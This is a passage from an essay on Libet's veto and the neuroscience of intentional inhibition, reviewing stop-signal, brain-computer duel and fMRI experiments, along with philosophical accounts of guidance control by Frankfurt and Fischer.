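Participants won about two thirds of the trials when the red light was random, but less than a third when it followed the computer's predictions. They did no better after being told about the predictions, and the shape of their RPs did not change, although half of them said after stage III that they had tried to act unpredictably or without thinking. In a conference abstract, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) took the participants' failure to win as a sign that people have very little voluntary control over the brain signals that predict their movements.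 But someone who cannot change her RP may still be able to stop the movement that usually follows it.

The timing of the red lights indicates how late people could stop. When people pressed despite the light, the light had nearly always come after the calf muscle became active. When they began to move but did not press, it had come earlier, as early as about 200 ms before movement onset. The transition between the two outcomes was gradual, as the race model predicts if stopping takes longer on some trials than on others. People hardly ever moved after a light that came more than 200 ms before movement onset, so Schultze-Kraft places the point of no return at about −200 ms. The RP begins well before that, so its start does not commit a person to moving.

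Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues add in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016) that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a person has passed it on any single trial.

### Cancelled movements and false alarms

In about a third of the trials, the light turned red and the participant did not visibly move. In some of these trials, the participant may have been about to press and stopped in time. In others, the computer may have mistaken a random fluctuation for an RP, so there was no movement to cancel. Because these trials had no movement onset, the researchers could not calculate how late the light had come.

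The silent trials provided indirect evidence that participants could stop if the red light came early enough. In many of these trials, the computer predicted the movement more than 200 ms before it began. It used the same method when the light was working, so it should have made similar early predictions then. Yet hardly any movements followed a red light that early. Participants probably had time to stop them, leaving trials without visible movement.

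The EEG before these red lights looked like an RP, but so would the EEG before false alarms, because the computer turned the light red only when it found that pattern. Schultze-Kraft therefore sought further evidence in event-related desynchronisation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms before and during movement, which has different sources in the brain from the RP. A second classifier tested for it in the half-second before each red light.

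Chance performance was 50 per cent. The classifier reached 50.5 per cent for the random lights of stage I, 58.9 per cent (significantly above chance) for lights without visible movement in the later stages, and about 65 per cent when people began to move or pressed the pedal. Schultze-Kraft concludes that at least some of the uncertain trials were real cancellations. The test does not show how many, and an accuracy of 58.9 per cent is too low to identify them individually.

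Even these trials may not all have involved a decision to move. On the late-decision account, people have not yet decided 600 ms before a movement, even if their brain activity is close to the threshold. A red light at that moment would prevent a decision rather than cancel one. Schultze-Kraft leaves open whether the RP begins before people start to prepare the movement. Either way, people could still avoid moving after the RP had begun.

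The late-decision account might also explain why people could not stop in the last 200 ms. In the accumulator model, activity crosses the threshold about 100 ms before the muscle becomes active. If a red light takes about 100 ms to affect this process, a light at −200 ms would take effect just as the activity reaches the threshold. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025) suggests that stopping might then be hard because repeated practice creates networks of brain cells that excite one another, and once enough of them are active, the activity may spread by itself. This result comes from a computer model, and the duel did not measure such a process.

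### Estimates from tones

Matsuhashi and Hallett's probe experiment gives a second estimate. *Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) reports that participants could no longer cancel a movement if a tone came less than about 130 ms before it.

Part of the 70 ms difference may come from the signals and limbs involved. People generally respond somewhat faster to sounds than to lights. Commands also take longer to travel from the brain to the foot (about 25 ms, by Schultze-Kraft's estimate) than to the hand (about 15 ms), but this is a difference of only 10 ms. The tasks also differed in a way that should have the opposite effect. Matsuhashi and Hallett's participants had to check whether they had an intention before they cancelled, while participants in the duel only had to recognise a red light. The extra step should slow stopping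 and move the limit further from the movement.

Tones can also affect the behaviour they are meant to measure. In Verbaarschot and colleagues' experiment with 16 people, participants acted about 300 ms sooner on average when there were tones, although the tones did not change the brain's preparation for the movement. Both estimates may therefore depend on the task, as Huang and colleagues' much earlier limit for typing also suggests.

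### Whether the window closes before it opens

Schurger and colleagues use the estimate of 200 ms against Libet's veto. The period in which Libet thought people could veto a movement begins at W, about −200 ms, just as stopping becomes impossible. If 200 ms replaces the 50 ms that Libet subtracted from the corrected W, the result is

150 − 200 = −50 ms

The person would become aware of the urge 50 ms after the last chance to stop the action. Schurger and colleagues conclude that "free won't" seems untenable.

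This calculation compares two different kinds of event. W is supposed to be the time at which a person is already aware of an urge, while the 200 ms start when the light turns red, before the participant has seen it. Someone who stops of her own accord does not need to see a light. If perceiving the light takes L milliseconds, the rest of the stopping process takes 200 − L, and the time left for a veto is

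150 − (200 − L) = L − 50 ms

If L is 100 ms, she has 50 ms.

But she also needs time to decide. Participants in the duel had agreed beforehand to stop whenever the light turned red, and they were watching for it. Someone who feels an unexpected urge has to consider whether to act on it, or at least notice something wrong with it. If this takes longer than L − 50 ms, her veto comes too late. The duel didn't measure how long it takes to perceive the light or how long a person would need to decide, so it can't show whether she would have time to veto.

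Recordings from muscles suggest that stopping can take effect sooner than the usual estimates of S imply. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* describes small bursts of muscle activity on trials where people managed to stop. In an experiment by Raud and Huster, these bursts peaked and began to fade about 150 ms after the stop signal, although the race model gave a stop-signal reaction time of about 200 ms. Atsma and colleagues found that the muscle was quiet again after 165 ms, while the model estimate was 244 ms. Both muscle timings include the time taken to perceive the signal. However, the muscles had already become active on these trials, so people stopped the movement after it had started but before it was complete.

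A person may also notice her own error without an outside signal. Foerster and colleagues (2022) describe a brain response that researchers associate with error detection, which peaks within 100 ms of a mistaken action. This makes it more plausible that an internal reason to stop could arise quickly, but noticing a mistake one has made is easier to time than deciding against an urge.

Schurger and colleagues' argument also depends on W, which is much less certain than the subtraction suggests. If people become aware of their intention a second or more before moving, as the probe experiments suggest, they have plenty of time to stop. If they become aware of it only 70 ms before moving, it is too late to stop, even by Matsuhashi and Hallett's limit of 130 ms. Uncertainty about W weakens the case against the veto but is not evidence for it.

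The averages also leave out variation between trials. Suppose that awareness comes at −150 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 60 ms, and the point of no return is at −200 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 40 ms. If the two vary independently, awareness comes before the point of no return on about a quarter of trials. The standard deviations are invented, but they illustrate that people might be able to veto some movements even if awareness comes too late on average. Libet only needed vetoes to be possible. But if people could veto only a quarter of their movements, that would still be a weak basis for holding them responsible for all the movements they fail to stop.

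### Stopping a movement that has begun

People can also stop some movements after the muscles have become active. In the duel, they did so in about 15 per cent of the trials in stages II and III. The pedal went down 316 ms after the muscle became active, so someone who became aware of an urge 150 ms before muscle activity would have had 466 ms before the press, or 266 ms after subtracting 200 ms for stopping. This is probably an overestimate, because a moving foot may be harder to stop, and most of the red lights that failed to prevent a press came after the muscle had become active.

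Schurger and colleagues define the point of no return as the moment after which a person can no longer withhold the muscle contraction. By that definition, a movement that stops halfway is a failed veto. In ordinary life, though, the effect of a movement often matters more than its first muscle activity. A man who reaches for the button to send an angry email can still pull his hand back before pressing it. He has less chance to stop if his finger is already resting on the button, because hardly any movement is left to interrupt.

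People can sometimes reverse a small finger movement after it has begun. Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024), in *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, asked 19 people to hold down a mouse button and release it at a go signal, unless a stop signal followed. A sensor on the button measured the finger's force. On average, each person stopped successfully on 171 trials, and in 42 of these the finger had begun to ease off the button but pressed down again before the button came up.

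On ordinary trials, the force began to fall about 120 ms before the mouse registered the release. Ramawat and colleagues looked for a point of no return in that interval. At the moment when the force was falling fastest, it was below about 0.7 newtons when people went on to release the button, and above about 1 newton (roughly the weight of a small apple) when they reversed the movement. People who had been pressing harder before the go signal started to release more slowly and were more likely to stop in time. How late a person can stop thus depends on the position and tension of the finger as well as on the brain.

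These participants were responding to signals, so the experiment does not show that they could have changed their minds unprompted in the same time. But it weakens the argument that nothing can be done in the last 200 ms, because a person who cannot keep a movement from starting may still be able to prevent its effect.

### Obeying a red light

Reimer (2022) points out in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that participants in the duel stopped in response to a computer's light signal, not spontaneously. This limits what the experiment can show about Libet's veto, which was supposed to be the person's own decision. The participants had made their decision when they accepted the rules, and after that they only had to follow the signal.

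A person can respond to an outside prompt and still make their own decision. In Reimer's example, someone is about to throw a banana peel into a bin, sees that it has no bag, and stops. The missing bag prompts her, but she stops because she does not want to dirty the bin, and nobody has told her to. Many everyday cancellations are probably like this. Participants in the duel had an instruction instead of such a reason, so the experiment left out the step in which a person judges that the action would be a mistake.

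Reimer also reports an objection by Deecke and Soekadar that even the movements in the duel were not truly self-initiated. The lights and the fixed time window influenced when participants intended to move, so the point of no return might differ for movements without such cues.

Reimer mainly criticizes how researchers describe stopping. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues compare the start of the RP to tipping over the first domino in a row, and a veto to removing a later domino before the others reach it. Reimer thinks this comparison treats the person as separate from her brain, like a driver who can control the car only by braking. He accepts that one set of brain signals can override another, but denies that the person herself intervenes in them. In his view, she changes her intention from pressing the pedal to keeping still. If the signals belonging to the new intention come too late, her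 foot twitches even though she no longer wants to move it.

This description avoids Libet's picture of a conscious mind intervening in the brain from outside, but it does not give the person more time to stop. The signals that accompany the new intention still have to overtake those that accompany the old one, and on Reimer's account the person fails to stop if the new signals are too slow.

The result about the RP does not depend on where the reason to stop comes from. If the start of the RP made a movement inevitable, a red light could not have prevented it either. The duel therefore shows that people can still avoid moving after the RP has begun, usually until about 200 ms before movement onset when the prompt is a light. Testing whether they can do the same without a prompt requires experiments in which they choose for themselves when to hold back.

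## What the brain does when people choose to hold back

Psychologists use the term intentional inhibition for holding back a prepared action by choice, without an outside signal to stop. *Intentional inhibition in human action* (Filevich and Kühn, 2012) gives the example of a woman posting a letter. Just before letting go of it, she wonders whether she put a stamp on the envelope and tightens her grip to check. She still wants to post the letter, but now she has a reason to stop.

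The action and the decision to stop it can each come from the person or from something outside her. The table follows Filevich and Kühn's scheme and adds the duel against the computer.

| Source of the action | Source of the stop | Everyday example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | Braking when a green traffic light turns red | Stop-signal task |
| Outside | The person | Resisting another biscuit from the tin | Rolling-marble task |
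| The person | Outside | Dropping a shady plan on noticing a witness | Matsuhashi and Hallett's tones, the duel |
| The person | The person | Deciding not to send an angry email just before clicking | Self-timed key presses that people cancel by choice |

Libet's veto belongs in the bottom row. It is the hardest case to study because the experimenter triggers neither the action nor the stop, and a successful stop leaves nothing to record.

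### Cancelling a key press in the scanner

Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for the brain activity behind such a stop. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity by a few seconds. Fifteen right-handed people watched a clock hand go round and had three seconds on each trial to press a key whenever they liked. Brass and Haggard also asked them to choose some trials on which to prepare to press and then stop at the last possible moment.

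After each trial, participants reported where the clock hand had been when they formed the intention to press. On cancelled trials there was no key press to mark the time, so these reports were the only guide to when the decision had occurred. The neuroscientist Martha Farah explains in *Saying no to yourself* that the reports allowed Brass and Haggard to identify the brain activity from around that moment. Errors in the reports matter little here because they are small compared with the seconds that blood flow takes to respond to brain activity.

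Brass and Haggard then compared cancelled actions with completed ones. The Neurocritic's *To Do or Not To Do* (2007), a blog post on the experiment, lists three areas that were more active when people cancelled: the dorsal fronto-median cortex (dFMC), on the midline of the brain above the eyes; the front of the left insula, a region folded beneath the side of the brain; and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side. When people completed the action, the primary sensorimotor cortex and the cerebellum were more active, as expected when a hand moves.

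Brass and Haggard concluded that the signal to stop came from the dFMC, which lies further forward than the supplementary motor area (SMA). Two correlations also supported their conclusion. Participants with a larger difference in dFMC activity between the two kinds of trial cancelled more often, and when the dFMC was more active, the motor cortex was less active. Both findings fit the idea that the dFMC works as a brake, but neither shows what causes what. People may cancel often because their dFMC responds strongly, or those who take the instruction to cancel more seriously may both cancel more often and think harder about it, which could raise dFMC activity. The correlation between individuals is also uncertain because there were only 15 participants.

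They took the activity in the insula as a sign of the frustration people feel when they cancel something at the last moment. This is a guess based on earlier research on the insula, since nobody asked the participants how frustrated they were.

The timing is also unclear, because an fMRI scan cannot show whether the dFMC became active before people stopped, as a brake would, or just afterwards, when they noticed that they had stopped. The Society for Neuroscience, the journal's publisher, noted in its press release *Area Responsible for 'Self-Control' Found in the Human Brain* (2007) that faster methods such as EEG would have to show whether the process of stopping fits between the conscious intention and the point of no return.

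The Neurocritic doubts that cancelling a key press has much to do with self-control, because pressing a button involves none of the emotion of screaming at another driver or gambling away one's savings. Farah replies that science often advances by simplifying, as Galileo did with frictionless planes. Her comparison works if the same process stops the button press and the scream, but the experiment could not establish that.

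### Whether there was anything to cancel

Intentional inhibition requires an action to inhibit, so Filevich and Kühn distinguish late inhibition, which blocks an action the person has already prepared, from an early decision not to act, after which the person prepares nothing. In Brass and Haggard's experiment, the participant wouldn't press the key in either case. A participant could have decided at the start of a trial not to press it, then spent the next three seconds waiting.

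Brass and Haggard answered this by pointing to the SMA and pre-SMA, which help prepare voluntary movements. These areas showed no significant difference between cancelled and completed actions, so they inferred that people had prepared equally in both cases. Farah adds that the SMA was active in both, which makes it less likely that participants had just been waiting.

But a real difference can fail to reach significance, especially in a small group. SMA activity also doesn't prove that someone intended to move. Participants had agreed to get ready on every trial, so a woman who had already decided not to press might still have mentally rehearsed the movement, which could also have engaged the SMA. Mele raised the same problem about Libet's prearranged veto, where everyone knew from the start that they would hold back. Brass and Haggard improved on that design by letting people choose which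 actions to cancel, but they could not check when in the trial people made the choice.

*EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* followed up the experiment using EEG, which tracks timing better. Participants again chose when to press a key and withheld some presses at the last moment. According to a later paper by Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, EEG activity preceded their decisions to hold back. But the result still depended on participants' own reports of when they had decided, and the design did little to prevent them from deciding early.

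### The rolling marble

Kühn, Haggard and Brass (2009) therefore designed a task that gave people a reason to be ready to act on every trial. Schel, Kühn and colleagues used a version of it with 24 adults in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* (2014). A white marble sat at the top of a ramp on the screen and began to roll after a variable delay. On 60 per cent of trials it turned green as it started, and participants had to press a button quickly to stop it from smashing at the bottom. On the rest it stayed white, and they could stop it or let it roll.

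Participants did not know until the marble moved whether it would turn green, so even those who had already decided to let a white marble go had to be ready to stop a green one. They also had little time to stop it. The green marble moved faster after each success and slower after each failure, and participants stopped it on 63 per cent of trials.

To keep the choices balanced, Schel and colleagues told participants that stopped and unstopped white marbles would fall into different baskets, which they should fill equally without counting. Participants let the marble roll on 53 per cent of white trials, and the order of their choices was close to random. They were less likely to let it roll after several green marbles in a row. Having just pressed the button several times seems to have made it harder to hold back, which suggests that they had to overcome some tendency to press.

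The same people also did an ordinary stop-signal task in the scanner. Choosing to let the marble roll and stopping on a signal involved many of the same areas: the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides and the pre-SMA. Schel and colleagues concluded that people use a common network for both kinds of stopping. The dFMC and the left inferior frontal gyrus, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, were also active when people chose to hold back, but this activity depended on what they had chosen before.

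The evidence for a common network has a weakness. To find the areas involved in choosing to hold back, Schel and colleagues compared trials in which participants let a white marble roll with trials in which they pressed for a green one. The white trials differed not only in the lack of a press but also in requiring a choice and showing a slower marble. Some of the shared activity might therefore come from the effort of departing from the usual response, which both tasks require, rather than from blocking a movement.

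The dFMC finding is a problem for the idea that the area is a brake. A brake should be active whenever someone holds back, whatever they did on earlier trials. If dFMC activity depends on earlier choices, the area may help people decide between the options, for example by keeping track of which basket needs another marble. This is only one interpretation, but it would also apply to Brass and Haggard's participants, who had to spread their cancellations over the experiment.

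Whatever the dFMC does, the marble task tests a different ability from Libet's veto. Libet's veto requires a person to notice an urge that arises without any prompt, and her time to decide begins when she becomes aware of the intention. In the marble task, she holds back a response to a marble that has begun to roll, and her time to decide begins when the marble moves.

### Bearing an itch or a pain

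In both tasks people also had little reason to choose one way or the other. In *Grin and bear it!*, Filevich and Haggard (2012) gave participants a reason to act by making it uncomfortable to hold back. Sixteen participants rested their right hand on a pad while electrodes on their left wrist delivered a current that caused an itch. Lifting the hand stopped the current. A green circle meant they had to lift the hand as soon as they felt the itch, a red circle meant they had to bear it for up to three seconds, and a yellow circle meant they could choose.

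People preferred to escape the itch, so Filevich and Haggard had to ask them to bear it on about half of the yellow trials and warned them if they strayed too far from that proportion. Participants lifted the hand on 46 per cent of those trials.

Since bearing the itch involved no movement, Filevich and Haggard measured how the brain responded to the itch itself. The response was stronger when people had chosen to bear the itch than when they had been told to, and weaker when they had chosen to escape it than when they had been told to escape. Researchers can therefore measure a decision not to act by its effect on what the person feels next, instead of relying on her memory.

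But it does not rule out an early decision. The yellow circle appeared about two seconds before the itch, so participants could decide to bear it before they felt anything. They were slower to lift the hand when the itch came without a coloured circle, which suggests that they usually prepared the movement in advance. But the comparison includes only trials in which people moved. Filevich and Haggard also acknowledge that participants may have been faster with a circle simply because they knew when the itch would come.

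Lynn and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of people who chose not to avoid pain. According to Zapparoli and colleagues, the experiment linked this kind of inhibition to the pre-SMA, as the marble task had. Such tasks are closer to ordinary self-control than Brass and Haggard's key press, because participants have to put up with something unpleasant to hold back.

### How far the brain areas agree

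The areas depend to a large extent on what researchers compare.

| Source | Comparison | Areas more active |
|---|---|---|
| Brass and Haggard | Cancelled with completed self-timed presses | dFMC, left anterior insula, superior temporal sulcus |
| Schel and colleagues | Letting a white marble roll with pressing for a green one, and areas shared with stopping on a signal | Parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, pre-SMA |
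| Zapparoli and colleagues, four "whether" studies | Self-chosen with signal-driven behaviour | Anterior and middle cingulate cortex, right insula, left inferior frontal cortex, putamen, thalamus |

Every row includes an area on the inner face of the frontal lobes, but the location varies. The pre-SMA lies well behind the dFMC, and the cingulate cortex lies below both. Kühn, Haggard and Brass also found dFMC activity in the original marble task, so the result rests on more than one experiment. But the results in Zapparoli's meta-analysis did not cluster in the dFMC.

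This is weaker evidence against the dFMC than it may seem. Comparing self-chosen behaviour with responses to a signal shows which brain activity is specific to choosing for oneself, whether the person then acts or holds back. Brass and Haggard instead compared holding back with acting. Each cluster also contained only three to five reported peaks of activity.

The insula appears in both sets of results, but on opposite sides of the brain. Zapparoli and colleagues connect it with the effort of deciding whether to carry out a planned action, while Brass and Haggard connect it with frustration. Since many tasks activate the insula, the scans alone cannot show which explanation is right. Zapparoli and colleagues also note that the putamen and thalamus belong to circuits that work abnormally in Tourette syndrome, in which people make movements they usually cannot hold back. This gives some independent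 support to the idea that these deeper areas help people stop themselves.

The dFMC does not seem to be specific to stopping either. *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states of others?* reports activity in a similar area when people who were gambling to win back their losses decided to stop. This fits a role in self-control, but as the title indicates, much of the same part of the brain is also active when people work out what someone else is thinking. Calling it a "veto area" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The area might help people consider what they are about to do from some distance, without itself sending a stop signal.

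The review also describes neurons in the pre-SMA of monkeys that had to abandon a habitual response and make a different one. These neurons fired before the movement began when the monkeys succeeded, and the monkeys failed when the neurons fired late. An fMRI scan cannot provide this kind of timing evidence. But the monkeys were responding to a change in the task, so these neurons may have no special role when an animal stops of its own accord.

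### Brain activity before a choice to delay

None of these scans shows what leads a person to hold back on one occasion and not on another. In *There Is No Free Won’t*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for brain activity that precedes the choice. They asked people to delay an action briefly instead of cancelling it, so that every choice ended in a key press they could time.

Participants saw a warning sign 700 ms before a coloured circle. The colour indicated whether to press a key as fast as possible, press after the shortest possible delay, choose between the two, or not press at all. The no-press trials were there to keep participants attentive. Instructed fast presses made up 43 per cent of the 560 trials, and participants could earn money only on these, by beating their average speed in the previous block. They therefore had good reason to prepare a fast press before they saw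 the colour.

While people wait for a signal to act, a slow negative voltage called the contingent negative variation builds up on the scalp. Filevich and colleagues measured it over three 50 ms periods in 13 people, after excluding a fourteenth for blinking too much. The voltage was more negative before participants chose a fast press than before they chose a delay. There was no such difference when the circle indicated which to do.

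In their abstract, Filevich and colleagues give these periods relative to the start of the action, but in their methods and results they give them relative to the coloured circle. The difference matters because 100 ms before a key press, a participant has already seen the circle and probably made her choice, so brain activity at that time could reflect the choice. Their argument depends on the times in the methods, which place the activity before she knew she would have a choice.

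The statistical evidence is modest. The contrast between chosen and instructed trials was significant in the two earlier periods but not in the last 50 ms. A direct comparison of the two kinds of free choice was significant only between −100 and −50 ms (p = 0.024). Filevich and colleagues did not correct for testing three periods. A simple correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the direct comparison would no longer be significant.

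Participants might also have decided before the circle appeared. Filevich and colleagues think this unlikely, because nobody followed an obvious pattern and free choices took 90 ms longer than instructed responses, which suggests people were still deciding. They also considered whether the "delayed" presses were lapses of attention, but such lapses usually slow people by no more than about 150 ms, and the delayed presses came about 600 ms later than the fast ones.

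It is less clear that participants made the choice Filevich and colleagues attributed to them on every trial. The researchers did not ask participants what they had chosen. They called the faster half of each person's free presses "rapid" and the slower half "delayed". If someone chose a fast press on 60 per cent of trials, this method would count some of those presses as delays. The free presses also split less clearly into fast and slow groups than the instructed ones did. Some slow free presses may have come from people who took a long time to decide and then pressed immediately.

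Even if the classification is correct, someone who waits half a second and then presses the key has only chosen when to act, and hasn't cancelled the action. Filevich and colleagues argue that she must briefly suppress the fast press, and the rewards in their experiment make that plausible. But stopping herself for a moment may be easier than abandoning an action she wants to perform, and it may involve different brain activity.

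The result may also reflect the action more than the decision to hold it back. A less negative voltage probably meant the participant was less prepared to press. She may then have chosen to delay because she had only a weak impulse to suppress. In the accumulator experiment with clicks, people likewise responded more slowly when the voltage beforehand was less negative, even though they had no choice to make.

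Filevich and colleagues compared averages, which does not show how well anyone could predict a single choice. Suppose that the voltages before the two choices have the same bell-shaped distribution but averages d standard deviations apart. Someone who guesses from the voltage which choice will follow is right with a probability of

Φ(d/2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With d = 0.2, the guess is right 54 per cent of the time, and with d = 1, 69 per cent. It would take a difference of about 3.3 standard deviations to reach 95 per cent. These values are only illustrations, but even a reliable difference between averages can be a slight bias that leaves most of the choice unexplained.

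Filevich and colleagues say that random fluctuation in the brain may "at least in part" cause such decisions. They also expect earlier brain activity to have much less influence when people have a strong reason to choose one option. As in Libet's task, their participants had no reason to care which option they chose.

### Mistaking a failure to stop for a choice

*Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (Kühn and Brass, 2009) casts doubt on the idea that people who can veto their actions consent to the ones they don't veto. Participants had to respond quickly to a signal. Sometimes a second signal told them to stop, and sometimes a different one let them choose whether to stop or go on. If they responded after the signal to choose, they then said whether they had decided to respond or had been too late to stop.

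Deciding takes time, so a response that follows a real decision should come later than one the person failed to stop. But some responses that participants described as chosen came so early that they were probably failures to stop. In those cases, the participants seem to have noticed that they had responded and concluded that they must have wanted to.

In Libet's view, a person consciously controls an urge either by cancelling it or by letting it proceed. If she cannot tell whether she let it proceed or was too slow to stop it, her feeling of having consented is poor evidence that she had a choice. Similarly, if brain activity approaches the threshold for a movement and falls back by itself, she might feel the urge fade and wrongly believe that she vetoed it.

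The participants had only a fraction of a second to decide, and either answer was plausible, so the experiment does not show that people are usually wrong about their choices. Someone who takes a minute to decide whether to send a letter is unlikely to confuse sending it with failing to stop herself. But Libet's veto also has to work in a fraction of a second.

### Whether a veto with unconscious causes is free

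Filevich and colleagues conclude that "free won't may be no more free than free will". Their conclusion depends on an argument with two premises:

1. If unconscious brain activity causes a decision, the person does not have conscious control over it.
2. Unconscious brain activity causes decisions to veto.

Therefore people have no more conscious control over a veto than over the impulse it stops.

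Libet can hardly reject premise 1, because he relied on it when he argued that conscious will does not start actions. He rejected premise 2, claiming that a conscious veto may not need unconscious preparation.

The experiment on delays gives premise 2 a little support. It found a difference in brain activity before decisions to delay an action, not to cancel one. Filevich and colleagues describe this activity as unconscious, but they did not ask whether participants had felt more or less ready to press before the circle appeared.

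Some inhibition happens without awareness. In *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action* (2007), Sumner, Nachev and colleagues used images that they hid from awareness by showing another image. These hidden images automatically inhibited a response in healthy people. Sumner and colleagues also studied two patients with very small injuries to the SMA or a neighbouring area that controls eye movements, and concluded that these areas are critical for unconscious control of movement. Injuries are stronger evidence than scans that an area is necessary. But automatic inhibition differs from deciding against an action, so the result doesn't show that every veto is unconscious.

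Libet could accept all these findings, since he allowed unconscious processes to influence a veto without determining it, and the voltage before the choice would be one such influence. As long as predictions from brain activity are imperfect, he can attribute whatever they miss to conscious will. But it might equally come from unmeasured brain activity or from chance, so imperfect prediction is compatible with a conscious veto but is not evidence for one.

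Libet's reply also creates a problem. The woman at the postbox tightens her grip because she remembers that letters need stamps and cares whether hers arrives. If her veto did not depend on any earlier brain activity, it would not depend on that memory or concern, and she would be as likely to stop with a stamp on the envelope as without one. To avoid this, Libet has to say that her reasons influence the veto without determining it. He then has to explain how the rest of the decision is up to her and not random.

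Compatibilists reject premise 1 instead. They point out that every decision has causes, and what matters is whether those causes include the person's own values and her understanding of the situation. If she kept the letter because she saw no stamp, and would have posted it had she seen one, her decision responds to reasons. It is no less hers because some of the activity behind it began before she was aware of it. If an outside force had clenched her hand regardless of the stamp, her keeping the letter would not have responded to her reasons.

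The participants in the delay experiment seem to have had this ability. They followed the instructed colours, and their earlier brain activity made no detectable difference when they did. That activity may have decided their choices only when nothing else did. A compatibilist can accept that random fluctuations settle such choices, as long as they do not settle the choices people care about. The experiment cannot show whether they do, because none of its choices had serious consequences.

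The compatibilist reply allows the veto to be free, but it also removes the reason for treating the veto as special. If a decision to stop can be free despite having unconscious causes, so can a decision to start. The woman who posts her letter because she has checked the stamp controls that action in the same sense as she controlled the decision to hold back. Libet wanted to grant people conscious control over stopping but not over starting, and the causes of the two decisions do not justify this distinction.

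## What kind of control a power to cancel gives

Even if people can veto a movement in time, and do so as freely as they make any other decision, they may still have little control over what they do, because a veto only determines whether something that has already started goes ahead. Philosophers have asked when the mere ability to step in amounts to control, and political scientists have worked out what voters can get if they can only reject a proposal.

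### Frankfurt's driver

*The Problem of Action* (1978), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives a persuasive example of control by someone who does nothing. A driver's car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and he is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

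Frankfurt argued against causal theories of action, which hold that a movement is an action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it. He thought it mattered more whether the person guides the movement while it happens. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but Carter notes that this is not an action on Frankfurt's account because the person does not guide it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends Frankfurt and calls guidance a passive form of control. He argues that it has to be passive because explaining action by control would be circular if control were itself something the person does.

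Control by readiness requires that the driver notices what is happening, understands it, can act in time, and would act if he had reason to. Each of these can fail on its own. If he is asleep, he will not notice the car drifting towards the ditch. If he has never driven in winter, he may notice a shiny patch on the road without understanding that it is ice. If he needs 50 metres to stop and the bend is 20 metres away, he cannot act in time. If he has resolved never to touch the brakes, he would not brake even with good reason.

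With luck, the car rolls home along the same path in all these versions, so the path does not show whether the driver was in control. That depends on what he would have done if something had gone wrong. Di Nucci suggests treating the ability to intervene as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. We would have to judge it from other occasions, such as earlier descents when the driver braked.

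Libet's veto often fails these conditions, because people sometimes move without first noticing an urge and usually cannot obey a stop signal in the last 200 ms before a movement. A person may therefore guide some of her movements in Frankfurt's sense and not others, even though the movements all feel alike to her.

### Steering and getting home

Frankfurt's example of the driver shows that an ability can give control without being used, but the driver can do much more than cancel. He can steer round a pothole, or press the accelerator where the road flattens out. Frankfurt defined purposive behaviour by adjustments that compensate for interference, so that the behaviour tends to succeed, and cancelling does not compensate for anything. A passenger on a mountain railway who can reach only the emergency brake may prevent a disaster, but she cannot get the train to the top if it loses power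 below the summit.

Mele objected to Frankfurt that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's movement unless he had some desire or intention about it. It is natural to say that he coasts because he wants to, which brings mental causes back into the explanation. Di Nucci replies that this shows only that the driver might intend to coast, not that he must. He may just intend to get home and let the car roll because rolling does not interfere with that.

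Di Nucci supports his reply with an argument by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to jump in after a drowning child. In her view, he stays on the bank because he did not form an intention to jump in, rather than because he formed one to stay out. If she is right, people can let things happen without a mental state causing them to.

In this dispute, the driver still aims to get home. Suppose instead that a man wakes up in a coasting car, with no idea where it is going or who put him there, and finds that the brake works. He satisfies Frankfurt's conditions as soon as he understands the situation. But it would be odd to say that he is driving somewhere, because the journey is not part of anything he set out to do.

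### Guidance control and regulative control

In *Precis of My Way*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2010) uses two cars to distinguish two kinds of control that usually go together. In the first car, he turns the wheel to the right and the car goes right, though he could have turned left. He has guidance control because he actually guides the car, and regulative control because he could have guided it differently. The second car has a steering fault that would send it to the right whichever way he tried to turn. He does not know this, turns right as he intended, and the fault plays no part. Here he has guidance control without regulative control.

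Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. He uses an example like John Locke's story of a man who stays in a room for his own reasons, unaware that the door is locked. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) say that a person has guidance control over an action, roughly, if it comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. "Mechanism" means the way the action comes about, for instance by ordinary deliberation. In Fischer's fuller account, responding to reasons involves recognising them and choosing in accordance with them.

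Frankfurt's guidance is therefore different from Fischer's guidance control. Frankfurt's driver must be able to intervene, while the driver of Fischer's faulty car need not be able to do anything else. Suppose that the controls of Frankfurt's coasting car have also failed without the driver's knowledge. He is as content as before, but he no longer guides the car in any sense, because he contributed only his readiness to intervene and he can no longer intervene. Fischer's driver still steers his faulty car round the corner. Someone who actively guides an action may therefore not need the power to do otherwise, but that power is the only control a person has if they can only cancel.

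A veto thus gives a person a narrow form of regulative control, a choice between performing the action she has an urge to perform and not acting. Fischer also warns that an alternative possibility cannot make a person responsible if it would have come about only by accident from her point of view. He calls such possibilities mere flickers of freedom. An urge that fades because brain activity happens to fall would be one. A veto is more than a flicker only if the person cancels the action for a reason.

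A power to cancel gives at most half of guidance control. Suppose a woman starts none of her actions herself but cancels the ones she has good reason to avoid. What she does then responds to reasons against acting but not to reasons for acting. If she remembers that a letter is confidential, she does not post it. But if she has an excellent reason to write to her sister and no impulse to do so arises, she writes nothing, and an even better reason would make no difference.

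### Responsibility for letting an action happen

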